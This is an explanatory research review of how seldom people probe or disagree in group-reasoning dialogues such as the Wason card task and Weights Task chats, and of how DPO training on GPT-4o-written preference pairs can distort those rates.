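# Rare probing and disagreement in dialogue data, and how model-generated training sets distort them

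## The task, the data and the training method

Developers usually train language models to answer whoever is typing. A smaller line of research aims to build models that join a group of people solving a problem together and ask a question when the group's reasoning needs one. *A Methodological Framework for Capturing Cognitive-Affective States in Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes an early laboratory study in which nine groups of three people worked out the weights of some blocks. Some groups included an AI agent meant to make the team pause and reflect.

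People working together seldom probe or disagree, so there are few examples from which a model can learn to do so. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) report an average of four or fewer such remarks per group in the two dialogue collections they used. Researchers therefore have a large language model write more examples, but its output contains a different mix of behaviours from human talk. How much that matters depends on the tasks, the form of the training data and how the training method uses that data.

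### Two group tasks

The psychologist Peter Wason devised his card task in 1966. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. If the cards show E, T, 6 and 9, most people pick E and 6, the two kinds of card the rule mentions.

The correct choice is E and 9. Only a card that pairs a vowel with an odd number can break the rule. The E might have an odd number behind it, and the 9 might have a vowel. The T cannot break the rule because it is a consonant. The 6 cannot break it either, because a vowel behind it would fit the rule and the rule does not apply to consonants. People who turn the 6 are looking for a case that agrees with the rule, a habit known as confirmation bias.

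Groups do much better at this than individuals. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, list three earlier experiments in which 9, 9 and 20 per cent of people working alone answered correctly, against 70, 50 and 63 per cent in groups. Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2023), in *DeliData*, collected 500 group chats about the task, mostly from paid online workers. Each participant answered alone, discussed the cards with the group, and then answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 11 to 33 per cent, a smaller gain than in the earlier experiments, though in a pilot with volunteers from a psychology department it rose from 19 to 57 per cent. In 43.8 per cent of the groups where at least one person was right after the discussion, nobody had been right before it, so they could not have copied the answer from a member who already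 knew it.

In the Weights Task, three people work around a table with a balance scale and five coloured blocks. They learn at the start that the red block weighs 10 grams and must find the other weights with the scale. Khebour, Brutti and colleagues (2024), in *When Text and Speech are Not Enough*, filmed ten groups for about 170 minutes in all. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) gives the other weights as 10 grams for blue, 20 for green, 30 for purple and 50 for yellow. The dataset's page, *The Weights Task Dataset* (2023), describes two further parts. The group first receives a sixth block and has to deduce its weight without the scale, from the pattern in the first five. The pattern is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each weight from the third onward is the sum of the two before it. The group then has to deduce the weight of a block that is not on the table. In both parts, a wrong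 first guess brings a hint and a second try.

A model that reads only text has the full Wason chats, but in the Weights Task it misses the pointing and lifting that show which blocks people mean by "these". Nath and colleagues therefore used transcripts in which annotators had replaced such words with the names of the blocks.

### Frictive states and interventions

People who work together build up common ground, the set of beliefs they all accept. In *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024) track it through the Weights Task by sorting propositions into open questions, claims with some evidence, and facts the whole group accepts. In one of their examples, a participant says that the red and blue blocks look about equal, and another agrees, so the equality becomes a shared fact. The first speaker then says that both weigh 10 grams. The other answers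 "wait, let's see", so that remains a claim with some evidence but no agreement.

Nath and colleagues define a frictive state as a point at which participants hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task, with one believing a proposition while another sees evidence against it. Some of these conflicts are harmless, but a state is *functionally* frictive when the conflict holds up the work or puts the result at serious risk. A friction intervention is an utterance that prompts the participants to reconsider their beliefs in light of the evidence, without necessarily taking a side.

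An invented exchange over the cards E, T, 6 and 9 shows the difference between a good intervention and a poor one. Ana proposes turning E and 6. Ben wonders whether they should also turn the 9, since there could be a vowel behind it. Ana replies that the rule is about even numbers, so odd ones don't matter. Chloe accepts E and 6, and Ben drops the question. The state is functionally frictive because Ana believes the group can ignore the 9, Ben has seen a reason to think otherwise, and they are about to submit a wrong answer.

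A good intervention at this point would be "Before we submit, what could be on the back of the 9, and what would each possibility mean for the rule?" It adds no facts and returns the group to the point where Ana and Ben differ. If Ana works through the possibilities, the exchange becomes productive disagreement, meaning disagreement that leads a group to re-examine its evidence or reasoning. A poor intervention would be "So are we all happy with E and 6?", which invites agreement and passes over Ben's doubt. Announcing that the answer is E and 9 would also be a failure, because Nath and colleagues want to protect the group's own deliberation and so do not want the model to give direct hints.

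Karadzhov and colleagues define a probing utterance as one that provokes discussion without introducing new information, and they divide such utterances into those about reasoning, the solution and the running of the conversation. Nath and colleagues treat probing utterances as one kind of friction intervention. But the annotators of the card-task chats also applied the label to requests for final agreement, including poor questions such as "are we all happy with E and 6?" A dataset can therefore match the human proportion of probing and still contain few questions that would help anybody.

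### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The usual training data for this purpose are preference pairs, each with a context $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the invented case, $x$ is the rule, the cards and the last few messages, $y_w$ is the question about the 9, and $y_l$ is the request for agreement. Nath and colleagues add a written description of the frictive state to each pair. In one of their pairs, from the Weights Task, the better response suggests double-checking the group's assumption that the weights go up in tens, and the worse one suggests that the increments might be random.

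A pair records only which of two responses is better in a given context. It doesn't show how often anyone should intervene, and somebody intervenes in every context in such a dataset.

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some assumption about how quality turns into choices. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the common one. It gives each response a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

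$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every response in a context changes nothing.

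### Reward with a penalty, and DPO

A model that simply maximised reward would put all its probability on whatever scored highest. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model as it stood before preference training. With $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the trained model gives to response $y$ in context $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the reference model's, training maximises

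$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over contexts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses from the model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among responses where the reward estimate is still accurate, and it preserves variety.

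The best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this formula. The objective for a single context can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$.

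This formula matters for rare behaviours. Suppose, for example, that every probing question earns one point more than any other kind of remark. The table shows how often the optimal model asks these questions when the reference model asks them 10 per cent or 1 per cent of the time.

| $\beta$ | Reference asks 10% of the time | Reference asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6.9% |
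| 0.1 | 99.96% | 99.6% |

A strong penalty for diverging from the reference model largely preserves that model's habits, but if the penalty is weak, a modest, constant preference for questions produces a model that does almost nothing but ask them. The objective keeps the rate of questions at a sensible level only if the reward depends on whether a question is appropriate at that point in the dialogue.

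The older way to reach this optimum is to fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then improve the language model by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ is far too large to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. What remains is a loss that a computer can evaluate directly from the two models' probabilities:

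$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, with larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the margin $m_\theta$ is measured from the reference model, so DPO raises the odds of the better response relative to their starting value. Suppose the reference model makes the request for agreement a hundred times likelier than the question about the 9. Training can make the question ten times likelier relative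 to the request, which lowers the loss on that pair, but the request is still ten times likelier than the question.

DPO is equivalent to the penalised optimum only when the model can assign any probabilities to the responses in each context. A neural network cannot, because it uses the same parameters for every context, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that DPO may therefore be fitting a reward that no setting of the parameters can express. In that case the result is a compromise, influenced most by the kinds of pair that occur most often in the data. It therefore depends on the sampling distribution, meaning the source, human or model, of the candidate responses. In the original method, both candidates come from the reference model. Nath and colleagues instead took theirs from OpenAI's GPT-4o and used them to train a different model, Meta's Llama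 3 8B. They hold that DPO depends heavily on this source, and propose a different loss.

### What people say, what models imitate and what would help

Work on this problem involves three distributions of utterances that are easy to confuse. The first is what people say in a given situation, and transcripts are a sample of it. The second is what a language model says when asked to imitate those people. The third is what a helpful participant ought to say.

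The card task shows the difference between imitating people faithfully and being a helpful participant. Most people start with the vowel and the even number, so a faithful imitation has to make that mistake about as often as they do. A model whose imaginary participants solve the puzzle at once is a bad imitation, even if its logic is good. A helpful participant should understand the mistake well enough to ask about it, without making it. Rafailov and colleagues draw the same distinction more generally, saying that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people share, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception half the time.

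Skew is a difference between how often behaviours occur in a dataset and how often they occur in the population it is supposed to represent, so it depends on the chosen target. Suppose people probe in one remark out of eight, and a synthetic dialogue, meaning one written by a model, has probing in one out of four. That is twice the human rate, but for teaching a model to be a helpful participant it might be too much, too little or the right amount. We cannot tell which from transcripts alone, because people who stay quiet may not have noticed a conflict, or may have judged it harmless. More probing is not always better, since Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could bring a collaboration to a halt.

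The context in a preference pair should resemble what people say, because the trained model will talk with people. The preferred response should resemble what a helpful participant ought to say, even though people in that situation may hardly ever say it. When one large model writes both, comparing them with human transcripts is therefore a fair test of the contexts but not of the preferred responses.

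## How often people probe or disagree in recorded dialogue, and why so seldom

The 500 chats about the card task are the best place to start counting, because they are entirely text and annotators labelled every message. Most of the participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) report that these chats averaged 3.16 people per group and 28 messages per chat, with eight or nine words per message. They also give partial credit for answers. Each of the four cards handled correctly earns a quarter of a point, so the usual mistake of choosing the vowel and the even number earns half a point. The average score was 0.59 before the discussion and 0.72 after it.

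### Counts from the two group tasks

The labels in the card-task chats come in layers. The first sorts messages into probing, other deliberation and neither. The second records whether a message concerns the running of the conversation (moderation), somebody's reasoning or a solution, or whether it agrees or disagrees with what someone said. A third adds details, for instance that a message suggests the opposite of what the group has been considering. Karadzhov and colleagues report these counts for the 14,003 messages:

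| Label | Messages | Share of all messages | Average per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, all kinds | 1,739 | 12.4% | 3.5 |
| Probing about moderation | 785 | 5.6% | 1.6 |
| Probing about a solution | 490 | 3.5% | 1.0 |
| Probing about reasoning | 464 | 3.3% | 0.9 |
| Agreement | 2,048 | 14.6% | 4.1 |
| Disagreement | 111 | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Suggesting the opposite | 45 | 0.3% | 0.1 |

One message in eight probes, but 45 per cent of these probing messages only manage the conversation. *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* (Nath, Venkatesha and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one that seems to be of this kind, in which a participant called Bee asks whether everyone is ready to submit. Only one message in thirty asks about somebody's reasoning, as in "Why did you think it wasn't 8?" The paper gives 3.46 probing utterances per group as evidence of how sparse the data are, but this figure counts every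 kind of probing, including requests for final agreement. The same chats contain fewer than one question about reasoning per group, so examples that could teach a model to question people's reasoning are nearly four times scarcer than the paper's figure suggests.

Disagreement is rarer still. Suppose every message had the same 0.8 per cent chance of being a disagreement, whatever came before it. The probability that a chat of 28 messages contained none would be

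$$(1-0.0079)^{28}\approx 0.80,$$

so about 80 per cent of chats would have no disagreement at all. In practice one disagreement tends to bring on another, and the more they cluster, the more chats go without. A lower limit follows without any such assumption. The 111 disagreements cannot appear in more than 111 chats, so at least 389 of the 500, or 78 per cent, have none.

The disagreement label probably misses some conflict, though. Each message can have only one label of the second kind, so "Not the 6, a consonant behind it wouldn't matter" could be labeled as either reasoning or disagreement. The 111 is best read as a count of messages whose main purpose was to disagree.

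Later papers give different figures for the same chats. Nath and colleagues report 14,003 utterances in their 2024 paper and 17,110 in their 2025 paper, with groups of five in both. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* reports groups of two to six. The people who collected the data report 14,003 utterances and groups of two to five, and theirs are the figures to follow. An online description of the file, *DeliData Dataset*, lists rows for the starting state and submitted answers as well as chat messages. Counting the non-chat rows as utterances might explain the extra 3,107 in the 2025 paper.

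Nath and colleagues looked for friction interventions of every kind in the Weights Task and found about four per group, or roughly one every four minutes, as the ten recordings average 17 minutes. Two annotators each labeled half the groups, a third labeled all ten, and the three then agreed on the final labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.632. It was calculated by comparing the initial labels with the final ones, which the same three people had chosen, so it is weak evidence that another team would identify the same interventions.

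In the 2024 paper from the same laboratory, Nath and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to find probing utterances in the same ten recordings, and it marked 194. The average lengths they report imply about 2,400 utterances in total, so the forty friction interventions marked by human annotators make up less than 2 per cent and the model's 194 probing utterances 8 per cent. The model's count should be the lower one, since probing utterances are supposed to be only one kind of friction intervention. It is higher partly because GPT-3.5 also marked requests for action, such as one participant telling another to move a block. Nath and colleagues suspect that this is noise from automatic labelling, but they also wonder whether such requests are a kind of probing that cannot appear in a task without objects.

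Labels that researchers made for other purposes don't settle the matter. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) examines "positive friction", which slows a dialogue but makes it more reliable. When GPT-4o sorted a sample of utterances from three dialogue collections, most types of utterance occurred both with and without friction. Any report of a probing rate should therefore include the definition used and who or what applied it.

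### Rates in other recordings

Agreement outnumbers disagreement in spoken conversation as well. Germesin and Wilson (2009), in *Agreement Detection in Multiparty Conversation*, used 20 meetings from the AMI corpus, in which four people take assigned roles, such as project manager and marketing expert, and design a remote control. The annotators found 636 agreements and 70 disagreements, or three to four disagreements per meeting of about half an hour.

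The Switchboard corpus consists of telephone calls in which strangers chat about a topic of general interest. In *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, Stolcke, Ries and colleagues sorted 205,000 utterances from 1,155 calls into 42 types. Of these utterances, 5 per cent accepted what the other person had said, 0.2 per cent rejected it, and 0.1 per cent signalled that the speaker had not understood, as in "Excuse me?" As with the card-task label, the figure for rejection understates disagreement, because callers often countered an opinion with one of their own, and those replies went into a different category.

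The ICSI corpus is the exception. It contains recordings of real research meetings at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. Germesin and Wilson cite earlier work in which 9 per cent of the stretches of speech between pauses were positive and 6 per cent negative.

| Recordings | Who is talking | Agreement | Disagreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Pairs of strangers on the phone | 5% | 0.2% | 25 to 1 |
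| Card-task chats | Small groups, mostly online workers | 14.6% | 0.8% | 18 to 1 |
| AMI | Four strangers playing roles | 3.6% | 0.4% | 9 to 1 |
| ICSI | Researchers at their own meetings | 9% | 6% | 1.5 to 1 |

The percentages are hard to compare because annotators divided the talk into different units and used different definitions. The ratios of agreement to disagreement are a little safer to compare. The ICSI annotators put one-word agreements in a separate class with murmurs of encouragement, which made up another 23 per cent. Even if everything in that class were agreement, the ratio would be only about 5 to 1. People who know each other and have a stake in the outcome may disagree more. Karadzhov and colleagues also labelled a small sample from another task, about deepfakes, and found 7 probing utterances and 2 disagreements among 110. That is too few for a reliable rate, but it gives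 no sign that the card task is unusual.

Clarification requests are close relatives of probing utterances. They ask what a speaker meant, or how to do what the speaker wants. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, compare four collections:

- In general conversation and meetings from the British National Corpus, 3.1 per cent of turns are clarification requests.
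- In phone calls to a travel agent, the share is 4.6 per cent.
- When one person tells another how to build a model plane, it is 5.8 per cent.
- In a video game where one player directs another around a building, it is 6.8 per cent.

The rate in the game also depends on the definition of a request. More than half of the requests ask how to carry out an instruction, as in "Do I take the stairs up or down?", and other researchers have treated these as ordinary questions. Without them, the rate drops to about 3 per cent, the same as in the meetings.

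Low averages can also hide short stretches with many questions. In one 17-turn extract from the game, the player following directions speaks nine times, and six of those turns are clarification requests. He is looking for a particular cabinet, but the cabinets aren't numbered and his partner has the map. People readily ask questions when someone else clearly knows something they need. In the card task, all the members see the same four cards and the same rule, so nobody is the obvious person to ask.

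### Why people agree and move on

Conversation analysts, starting with Harvey Sacks and Anita Pomerantz, noticed that people deliver agreement and disagreement differently. Someone who offers an opinion or a proposal expects agreement, and people tend to give it at once and briefly. When they disagree, they are more likely to hesitate, soften the reply and explain themselves. The field calls such a reply *dispreferred*, which describes how people deliver it, whatever they may privately want.

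In the AMI meetings, an agreement averages 2.9 words and a disagreement 6.3. Germesin and Wilson mention an earlier suggestion that people who disagree have to give more of their reasons. In the Switchboard calls, a "yes" follows 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions and a "no" follows 14 per cent. Stolcke and colleagues take this as confirmation that "no" is dispreferred, but it is weak confirmation because people often ask a question when they already expect a "yes". The difference in length is better evidence because it bears directly on the effort of disagreeing.

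Germesin and Wilson suggest that politeness may explain why participants in the AMI meetings, who had never met before, disagreed so little. The contrast with the ICSI researchers fits that idea, but the card-task chats fit it less well. Participants in those chats typed under aliases such as Emu and Koala, mostly to people they would never meet. They had little standing to lose, yet they agreed 18 times as often as they disagreed.

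A simpler reason why a group solving the card task might not disagree is that most people make the same mistake. If three members have each already chosen the vowel and the even number, they have nothing to disagree about, and each hears two others confirm the answer. By the definition that Nath and colleagues use, such a group isn't in a frictive state, because its members' beliefs don't conflict, but a question about the odd number would still help it.

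People also stop checking once they have reason to think they have understood each other. Benotti and Blackburn summarise an account by the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a listener has to attend to the speaker, make out the words, recognise what the speaker means, and take up what the speaker proposes. Success at any step is evidence of success at the earlier ones. If Anna asks Barny to sit down and he sits, she knows that he was listening, heard her and understood her, so she has no reason to ask. If he only repeats her words, she knows that he heard them but not that he understood.

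This works well for instructions, where people can see the result, but less well for reasoning. Benotti and Blackburn point out that "ok" is ambiguous even after an instruction, since it can mean that the listener heard, understood or has already done the thing. Suppose someone in the card task proposes E and 6 and another member types "ok". The proposer can take this as a sign that the other person read the message and will go along with it. The conversation can then continue without anyone finding out whether that person worked out what could be on the back of the 6. In the Weights Task, putting a block on the balance scale can reveal a wrong guess about it, but choosing which cards to turn over gives no such feedback.

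Groups also tend to talk about what everybody already knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus described this bias in 1985, and Karadzhov and colleagues list the resulting failure to share knowledge among the ways in which group decisions go wrong. A little arithmetic shows how the bias can arise without anyone holding back on purpose. If each person who knows a fact has an independent chance $p$ of mentioning it, and $k$ people know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

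$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each member of a group of three mentions a fact they know with probability $p=0.3$, a fact that all three know comes up 66 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. Members have the same facts in the card task, so the result applies to ideas only by analogy. Several members could propose the obvious answer, but a doubt about it may occur to only one, and it goes unspoken if that person says nothing.

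Confusion doesn't reliably produce questions either. Benotti and Blackburn argue that too much uncertainty tends to reduce clarification requests, because people prefer to ask when they have a good guess to offer. Someone who has seen the red button can easily ask "By pushing the red button?", but someone who no longer follows the conversation at all has to admit that in front of the others. They suggest that a long conversation helps because the participants build up shared background from which to form guesses. The video game dialogues run from 400 to 1,500 turns, while the typical card-task chat ends after 28 messages, before much shared background can build up.

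Other people notice a conflict but keep quiet. They may think it harmless or defer to what the others seem to want. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford list deference to other members' preferences, including preferences those members do not hold, among the causes of bad group decisions. In a group like that, each person could doubt the answer, mistake the others' silence for confidence, and go along with it.

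These explanations are hard to tell apart in a transcript. A group that sends three messages of agreement and submits E and 6 might consist of three people with the same wrong idea, or of two such people and a third who had doubts but didn't want to make a fuss. The difference matters to anyone designing an intervention, because an invitation to speak helps only when someone already has a doubt. When nobody does, the group needs a question that raises one.

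### How collecting and transcribing the data add to the shortage

Probing and disagreement are rare partly because of how researchers record people. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford themselves call the card-task discussions brief and low in commitment. An online worker loses little by submitting a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, and a long argument with strangers takes time the worker could spend on the next paid job. Switchboard callers had no joint decision to make, so a caller who thought the other was wrong could let it pass.

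A scenario can also make people more agreeable than they would be in their own affairs. In the AMI meetings, participants play roles such as marketing expert and industrial designer, and they have half an hour to design a product that no one will build. Germesin and Wilson reasonably consider these conversations natural human interaction, but a person in an assigned role has less reason to defend a position than a designer whose own product is under discussion.

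In the video game, by contrast, players knew they would earn less if they pressed the wrong buttons or put things in the wrong cabinets. Benotti and Blackburn hypothesize that irreversible actions are one of six conditions that raise the number of clarification requests. The others are a definite task, unequal knowledge, immediate feedback from the world, a shared view of the scene and a long conversation. Their data can't test these conditions separately, because the four collections differ in several of them at once. The card-task chats meet only two of the conditions, a definite task and a shared view. They lack the other four: nobody is given more knowledge than the others, no card turns over to show that someone is wrong, the chats are short, and participants can withdraw a bad suggestion in the next message.

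Discarding conversations may also change the recorded share of probing and disagreement. Karadzhov and colleagues kept 500 conversations and discarded 160, nearly a quarter of the total. Chats that go badly may well have a different share from the rest, though it isn't obvious whether it would be higher or lower. A group has less discussion of any kind after two people leave, but a group that quarrels has more disagreement than most.

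Written transcripts also leave out some of what people do. Khebour and colleagues describe how participants in the Weights Task share what they know through speech, gesture and action. Someone who doubts that two blocks weigh the same can silently put them back on the scale, and someone who wants an explanation can raise an eyebrow. Filling in the names of the blocks does not restore these signals, and Nath and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a gesture or an action might itself be a probing intervention. The count of about four per group may therefore be low because some of the probing was silent. The recordings also come from a narrow group. *How Good is Automatic Segmentation as a Multimodal Discourse Annotation Aid?* (2023) describes university volunteers aged 19 to 35 who spoke English during the task but had a variety of native languages. Some of them may have found it easier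 to nod than to phrase a tactful objection in English.

Transcripts also lose tone of voice. Stolcke and colleagues had the Switchboard calls labelled from transcripts alone, then had some relabelled by listening to the audio. At most 2 per cent of the labels changed for most types of utterance, but up to 10 per cent changed for agreements and for murmurs such as "uh-huh". "Yeah" can mean "I agree", "go on" or, with the right intonation, "I'm not so sure", and it is written the same way each time. The effect is too small to explain a ratio of 25 to 1, but it blurs the distinction that matters most here, between accepting a claim and only letting it stand. The card-task chats avoid this problem because the participants communicated only by text, so they had to either type out a doubt or drop it.

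### Whether the missing questions were needed

People in a conversation may say nothing because there is no conflict, because nobody notices one, or because somebody notices it and decides not to speak. Not every silence in a transcript can therefore be used as an example of when to stay quiet. In *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), participants in 18 real working meetings confirmed an average of 2.89 unvoiced disagreements per meeting, although they had all believed that they agreed.

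A hypothetical example shows how missed questions can distort training data. Suppose a set of chats contains 100 points at which someone could ask a question, and a question would help at 10 of them. The participants ask at 3 of those 10 and at 2 of the other 90. They are right to stay silent at 88 of the remaining 95 points, so silence looks like a reliable label, correct 93 per cent of the time. But a model that learned from those labels would learn to stay silent at 7 of the 10 points where a question would help, which are the cases people want the model for.

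The opposing view is that people ask seldom because asking has a price, and that their restraint is mostly sensible. A question stops everybody, including those who had understood. It pays for the group only if

$$p\,L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the question leads the group to correct a mistake, $L$ is what the mistake would cost, and $c$ is the cost of the interruption. If a question takes half a minute from each of four people, it uses two minutes of their time in all. With a one-in-ten chance of catching a mistake, it is worth asking only when the mistake would waste more than twenty minutes. Many small misunderstandings cost less than that, and some clear themselves up.

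Several of the findings above fit this view. The highest rate of clarification requests comes from the game in which mistakes cost the players money, so people seem to ask more when $L$ is large. All ten Weights Task groups found the correct weights with only about four friction interventions each, which suggests that few needed questions went unasked. Nath and colleagues agree that an intervention at an arbitrary moment is a distraction.

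The card task is harder to reconcile with the opposing view. Two thirds of the participants still had the wrong answer after talking, so for most of them the discussion ended too soon, at least if the aim was to be right. The inequality also describes the group as a whole, but each person decides whether to speak. Whoever asks a question bears most of the awkwardness, while everyone benefits. In a group of four, someone who weighs only a quarter of the benefit against the drawbacks of asking, including embarrassment, will stay quiet in many cases where a question would help the group. People can therefore act sensibly in their own interests and still ask too few questions for the group's good. The opposing view seems about right for the Weights Task. For the card task, it probably explains why the participants stopped, but it doesn't show that stopping was a good idea.

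Karadzhov and colleagues give a more direct comparison of whether groups that probed more did better. In groups that reached the correct answer although no member had started with it, 17.3 per cent of messages were probing, against 14.4 per cent in the comparison groups. These percentages seem to leave out messages that were neither probing nor other deliberation. Calculated that way, the rate for the whole collection is 16.2 per cent, so neither figure is comparable with the 12.4 per cent in the table. The difference between the groups is small in absolute terms, at about three additional probing messages for every five chats of average length.

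The comparison can't show that probing helped those groups find the answer. A group in which nobody starts out right has more to work out than a group in which one person can explain the solution, and working things out involves asking questions. Progress toward the answer could also prompt probing, because once somebody glimpses that the 9 might matter, the others have something new to ask about. And people who are curious or patient may both probe more and reason better, in which case adding questions to a group of less patient people might not help.

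To see which kinds of probing go with a wider discussion, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford counted the distinct solutions each group mentioned and correlated this number with the number of probing messages of each kind. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect positive one. The correlation was 0.41 for probing about reasoning, 0.26 for probing about solutions, and −0.02 for moderation. The number of distinct solutions also had a correlation of 0.28 with how much the group's score improved.

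Chat length is unlikely to fully explain the correlation between questions and solutions. Longer chats have room for more of both, but they also have room for more moderation, which shows no relation to the number of solutions. Part of the correlation may also come from counting solutions by tracking which cards people mention. A participant who asks "7 and U?" has probed about a solution and mentioned one in the same message. Questions about reasoning often name a card too, though a plain "why?" does not.

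The difference between reasoning and moderation is the most useful of these results for building a training set, because it suggests that the 785 messages about moderation are poor examples for a system meant to widen a discussion. That leaves 954 probing messages about reasoning or solutions in 500 chats, fewer than two per group. We cannot tell from the chats whether such questions cause a group to do better. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford suspect that successful groups both produce varied discussions and benefit from them, and say that a decisive answer would require studies in which researchers intervene.

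## Generating the missing examples with a large model

The 954 human messages that probe somebody's reasoning or a solution are far too few to train a language model with eight billion parameters. According to *DiscussLLM* (2025), developers used to fill such gaps by paying crowdworkers to produce specialised dialogue, which was slow and expensive. Many now have a large language model write the dialogue instead.

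Nath and colleagues used GPT-4o to add interventions to human transcripts and to write new dialogues. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, from the same laboratory, describes a role-play in which GPT-4o intervenes in a conversation and also plays the people who respond.

| Method | Who wrote the conversation | Interventions per conflict | Does the group respond? | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
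| Annotating card-task chats | People | 2 | No | 6,238, or 68,618 with swapped cards |
| Writing Weights Task dialogues | GPT-4o | 6 | No | About 56,700 |
| Role-play from card-task chats | People at first, then GPT-4o | Several | Yes | 6,000 before card swapping |

### Adding interventions to human talk

Nath and colleagues set aside 50 of the 500 card-task chats for testing and gave GPT-4o stretches of 15 messages from the rest. Their prompt contains the rule, the correct answer and a definition of a frictive state. It then asks for "[N] frictive states with their resolutions", with a number in place of N. For each frictive state, GPT-4o has to supply:

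- the message where the conflict occurs
- the beliefs that conflict, and why the conflict affects the group's reasoning
- a better intervention, with a one-sentence reason and a score
- a worse intervention, also with a reason and a score.

The same model finds the conflict, writes both candidate interventions and picks the better one, all in a single response. The better interventions average 8.03 out of 10 and the worse ones 3.96.

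Short stretches save money and reflect the idea that people attend to only a limited part of a conversation at a time. Fifteen messages cover about half of an average chat. In the Weights Task, Nath and colleagues used stretches of ten utterances, less than a minute of talk. If somebody misread the scale five minutes earlier, the stretch given to GPT-4o could include the resulting confusion but not its cause. They kept the 4,299 pairs from these recordings for testing.

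They also told GPT-4o to skip any card-task message that annotators had already labelled as probing, along with the message before it. Of the 6,238 training pairs, 476 (7.6 per cent) came from human probing, and GPT-4o found the conflicts for the other 5,762.

The main reason to start from human transcripts is that the trained model will have to deal with the same kind of talk, including typing errors, half-finished thoughts and real mistakes. *PeerMathDial* (2026) supports this. It collects 55 unscripted conversations in which school students solve mathematics problems in small groups, and its tests show that current models still struggle to reproduce how the students work together. But only 27 students took part, and the Weights Task has only ten groups. The later messages in a transcript are also fixed. If GPT-4o inserts a good question after message 12, message 13 is still what somebody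 typed in the original chat, so nobody learns whether the question would have helped.

To check the rankings, Nath and colleagues showed two undergraduates 50 pairs from each task and asked which intervention would better prompt the group to reflect without giving away the solution. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for the card task and 0.58 for the Weights Task, and conclude that GPT-4o's preferences match human ones. This is good evidence about which of two interventions is better, especially for the card task, but it doesn't show whether the conflict GPT-4o described existed or whether anyone should have spoken at that point.

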